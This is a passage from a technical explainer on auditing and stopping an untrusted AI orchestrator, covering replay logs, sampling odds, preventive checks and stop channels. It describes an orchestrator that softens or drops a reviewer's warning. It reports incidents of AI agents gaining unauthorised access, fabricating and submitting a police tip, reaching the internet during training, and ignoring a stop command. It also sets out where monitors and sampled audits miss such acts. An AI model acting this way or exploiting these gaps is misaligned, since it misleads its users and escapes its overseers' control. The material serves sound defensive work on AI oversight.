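A language model can meet the first condition even though it chooses its words partly at random, because the random numbers come from a formula that starts from a number called a seed. If the log includes the seed, the replay will produce the same words. Haeberlen and colleagues handled other programs this way, and also logged the time of each event. The log must also contain the results of every web search and test run, since repeating them later might give different results.

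Rounding is a harder problem. As with the interceptor programs, adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different result. Companies that run models process several customers' requests in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. If two words are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then change too.

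Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab measured this effect in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). They gave the model Qwen3-235B the same prompt 1,000 times, with random choices switched off, and got 80 different answers. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, then began to diverge. When the researchers rewrote the calculations so that the order of additions no longer depended on the batch, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, the rewritten calculations took 42 seconds instead of 26.

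An auditor can instead accept small differences. In *DiFR* (2025), Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues had a trusted copy of the model process the same text with the same seed, and measured how far the recorded tokens were from the ones the copy would have generated. With 300 tokens of output, they could almost perfectly distinguish the original model from a heavily compressed version. Checking a finished text is quicker than generating it, because the copy can process all the tokens at once.

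Either method requires a copy of the model. Customers of Anthropic and OpenAI don't have one, so the provider would have to run the replay or let an outside auditor do it. The provider would also have to keep each old version of the model for as long as it might need auditing. Haeberlen and colleagues recommend keeping logs for months.

The harness can hold the orchestrator's key and sign each outgoing message. The signature then shows that the harness received this text from the orchestrator, which is enough for an audit.

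Regular checks by an honest node are straightforward in the payment system, where every component but the orchestrator is trusted. In a larger network, some witnesses may be faulty. Let N be the number of nodes, φ the largest share that may be faulty, and P the acceptable risk that some node has only faulty witnesses. Each node then needs

ln(1 − (1 − P)^(1/N)) / ln φ

witnesses, rounded up. For 1,000 nodes, of which a tenth may be faulty, and a risk of 0.1%, this is six witnesses per node. Removing the risk entirely would take 100. But the formula assumes that the witnesses' faults are unrelated, and six witnesses that run on the same model are little better than one. Fortunately, a witness doesn't have to be a language model, because an ordinary program can check the hashes and compare the outputs.

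### What a successful replay proves

PeerReview compares each node with a reference implementation, a program that defines how the node should behave. This makes sense for a file server because engineers wrote its program to store files correctly, so a server that departs from the program is doing something wrong. For an orchestrating model, the only available reference is the model itself, so a match doesn't show that the model behaved correctly.

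If an untrusted orchestrator turns "do not release until the refund bug is fixed" into "the reviewer had a comment about refunds", the witness can run the same model with the same inputs and seed and will get the same sentence, so the check passes. The replay proves that this model wrote the sentence and that nobody substituted another model, edited the output or added secret instructions, but it doesn't show that the sentence is an honest account of the reviewer's note. Attested hardware gives similar assurance while the system is running and has the same limitation.

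Haeberlen and colleagues describe this limit as the difference between the letter and the spirit of the law. Their example is a storage network whose members declare how much space they will contribute. If the rules allow members to declare zero, an audit cannot expose those who use the network and contribute nothing, but if the rules set a minimum, it can expose anyone below it.

A developer can likewise turn some of an orchestrator's duties into rules that an ordinary program can check against the logs:

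- Every hold reached the release program within five seconds.
- Every release followed a valid approval of the same code.
- Every worker received the user's safety requirements word for word.
- Every quotation in a report appears in the signed note that it cites.

Haeberlen and colleagues suggest replacing the replay with direct checks like these when a specification exists. Such checks don't need a copy of the model or identical outputs, so they avoid the problems with access and rounding. They are also more useful than a replay for checking an untrusted orchestrator, because they compare its behaviour with what the developer wanted rather than with what the same model would do again.

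The logs can't confirm facts from outside the system. For example, they can prove that the orchestrator told the reviewer that the shop gives goodwill refunds, but not that the shop does so.

### Who selects the records

The harness should give auditors the original log entries and let them decide what to read. Several agents can produce far more text in a week than a person can read, and an orchestrator is good at condensing long texts. But an orchestrator that left a warning out of its report to the user can also leave it out of its summary of the logs.

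A selection of records can leave out something serious even when nobody intends it to. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company had found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. The AI agent that did the searching missed a set of relevant transcripts. Staff came across these in August while gathering material for METR, an independent evaluator, and found a fourth incident from January.

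Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts in two stages. The first looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%. Claude reviewed these in the second stage. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. Starting with a broad set of transcripts and narrowing it by a fixed rule is a good model for auditing an orchestrator, because the rule doesn't depend on what the orchestrator treats as important. But a developer who suspects a model should have a different model, or a person, do the second-stage review.

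### What a random sample can miss

Checking every message by hand takes too long, so auditors often check a random sample. If they check a share c of all messages and the orchestrator has altered n of them, the chance that they check none of the altered ones is

(1 − c)ⁿ.

With a 5% checking rate, a single altered message has a 95% chance of going unchecked. The chance that 60 altered messages all go unchecked is about 5%. The table gives this chance for other numbers.

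| Messages altered | 1% checked | 5% checked | 20% checked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 99% | 95% | 80% |
| 5 | 95% | 77% | 33% |
| 20 | 82% | 36% | 1% |
| 60 | 55% | 5% | Below 0.001% |

These figures assume that auditors recognise every altered message they check. If they recognise only 60% of the altered messages they check, a 5% sample is only as effective as a 3% sample with perfect recognition, and the chance of missing all 60 altered messages rises from 5% to 16%.

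Sampling would therefore probably reveal an orchestrator that regularly tones down the reviewer's comments, but probably not one that does so only once, before the most important release. To have a 95% chance of catching one altered message, auditors would have to check 95% of all messages.

Checking all the important messages takes little extra work if they are rare. With one critical warning in 10,000 messages, a 5% sample means 500 checks, and always including the warning adds at most one more. The harness should decide which messages are critical from fixed features, such as the sender and a field marked "hold", not from a label that the orchestrator supplies. The harness should also choose the random sample itself, after the orchestrator has committed to the messages.

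Auditors looking for omissions should sample notes from the reviewer's log and check what happened to each one. A sample of the orchestrator's outgoing messages can't include a warning that the orchestrator never forwarded.

### When detection comes too late

PeerReview detects a fault only after the fault has affected an honest node. Haeberlen and colleagues say such detection isn't enough when the damage is serious and permanent, as when a faulty system deletes every copy of a file or a cash machine pays out money it shouldn't. In the payment system, the developer can restore an earlier version of the code in minutes but may never recover the money it wrongly refunded.

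Detection can also take a long time. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* described four types of unintended action by Claude models. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages during a test, and one of the pages was a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder. The model made up a tip about someone seen in the area and submitted it.

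Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model sent the tip on 18 July, Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, and the police learned of it on 7 or 8 October. The police system had marked the tip as spam, so nobody investigated it, but the department called the delay "unacceptable". The model's instructions had forbidden it to log in, make purchases or submit anything destructive, but hadn't ruled out submitting forms, so an audit against those rules might have passed the false tip.

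The model wasn't an orchestrator, and Anthropic doesn't think it was trying to mislead anyone to achieve a goal. The case is relevant because Anthropic could reconstruct what had happened once it looked, but it didn't look until more than ten weeks later. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), Anthropic acknowledged that it monitored some high-risk tests as they ran but generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts afterwards.

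Anthropic had by then added a classifier that examines each action before it runs. If it detects an attempt to break out of a test environment, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Bot Mutiny reports that after the police case, Anthropic also switched off live internet access for all its internal tests until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches this kind of behaviour.

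Preventive checks delay every action they cover, and false alarms interrupt good work. A developer can therefore reserve them for actions that nobody can undo, such as paying a refund, sending an email or deleting the only copy of a file, and rely on later audits for drafts and code changes on a test server. The harness should decide from the type of action whether it needs a preventive check, because an orchestrator that could label a payment as reversible could avoid the check.

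### A stop command with its own channel

If prevention fails, the damage depends on how long the system keeps running. That includes the time taken to notice the problem, decide what to do and carry out the stop. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes the company's safeguards from training to release, including a central system for stopping research jobs. OpenAI's *Control Room* explains that this system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

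Deciding to stop a system can take much longer than stopping it. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes how, in September, an OpenAI research agent reached the internet during training and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but the job stopped only after two and a half hours. If faulty payment software lost $100 a minute for that long, the shop would lose $15,000. A further 35 seconds would add only $58. The payment system's developer should therefore decide in advance which alarms stop the system automatically, and let people investigate afterwards.

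A stop command must not depend on the orchestrator. If the user types "stop" into the conversation, the orchestrator can ignore it or fail to pass it on to the workers, and the missing-path theorem applies. An honest model can fail in the same way, as Summer Yue's email agent did when it kept deleting messages after being told to stop. The command should go to the software that runs the model, which can cut off the model's computing time regardless of what the model writes.

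日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI's system stops a job where the model's output is produced, so it works even if the researcher's own program has no stop function. The system checks whether each job still has permission to use the model. It briefly stores recent permissions to avoid repeating the check, which causes the 35-second delay in stopping a job. OpenAI is trying to reduce this delay to zero.

OpenAI has designed its control system so that the models' output stops if the control system goes down. This applies the "do not act" default to the whole system. A developer could do the same by making the orchestrator's permission to run expire after 30 seconds unless the harness renews it. Cutting the control channel would then stop the orchestrator within 30 seconds, whereas an orchestrator that stops only on command would keep running. However, a fault in the control system would also stop legitimate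 work.

Stopping the orchestrator doesn't cancel instructions it has already sent. The coder may still be working on its last assignment, and the faulty software on the live servers will keep paying refunds even if every model is stopped. The stop command therefore has to reach the workers and the release program separately, and the developer has to define a safe state for each. For the shop's software, this could mean switching off instalments and holding all refunds until a member of staff approves them.

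Each component should confirm with its own signature that it has stopped, because a message from the orchestrator that "all work has stopped" does not prove that it has. Restarting should be harder than stopping, because a false stop command costs the shop some sales, but a false restart reactivates the refund bug. Any trusted component could therefore be allowed to stop the system, while only the user can restart it. The user should sign and number each restart command so that nobody can reuse an old one.

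A stop channel that nobody uses may be broken for months before anyone notices. Renewing permission every 30 seconds tests part of the channel, but the developer still needs occasional drills to check that the workers, the release program and the shop's software reach their safe states.
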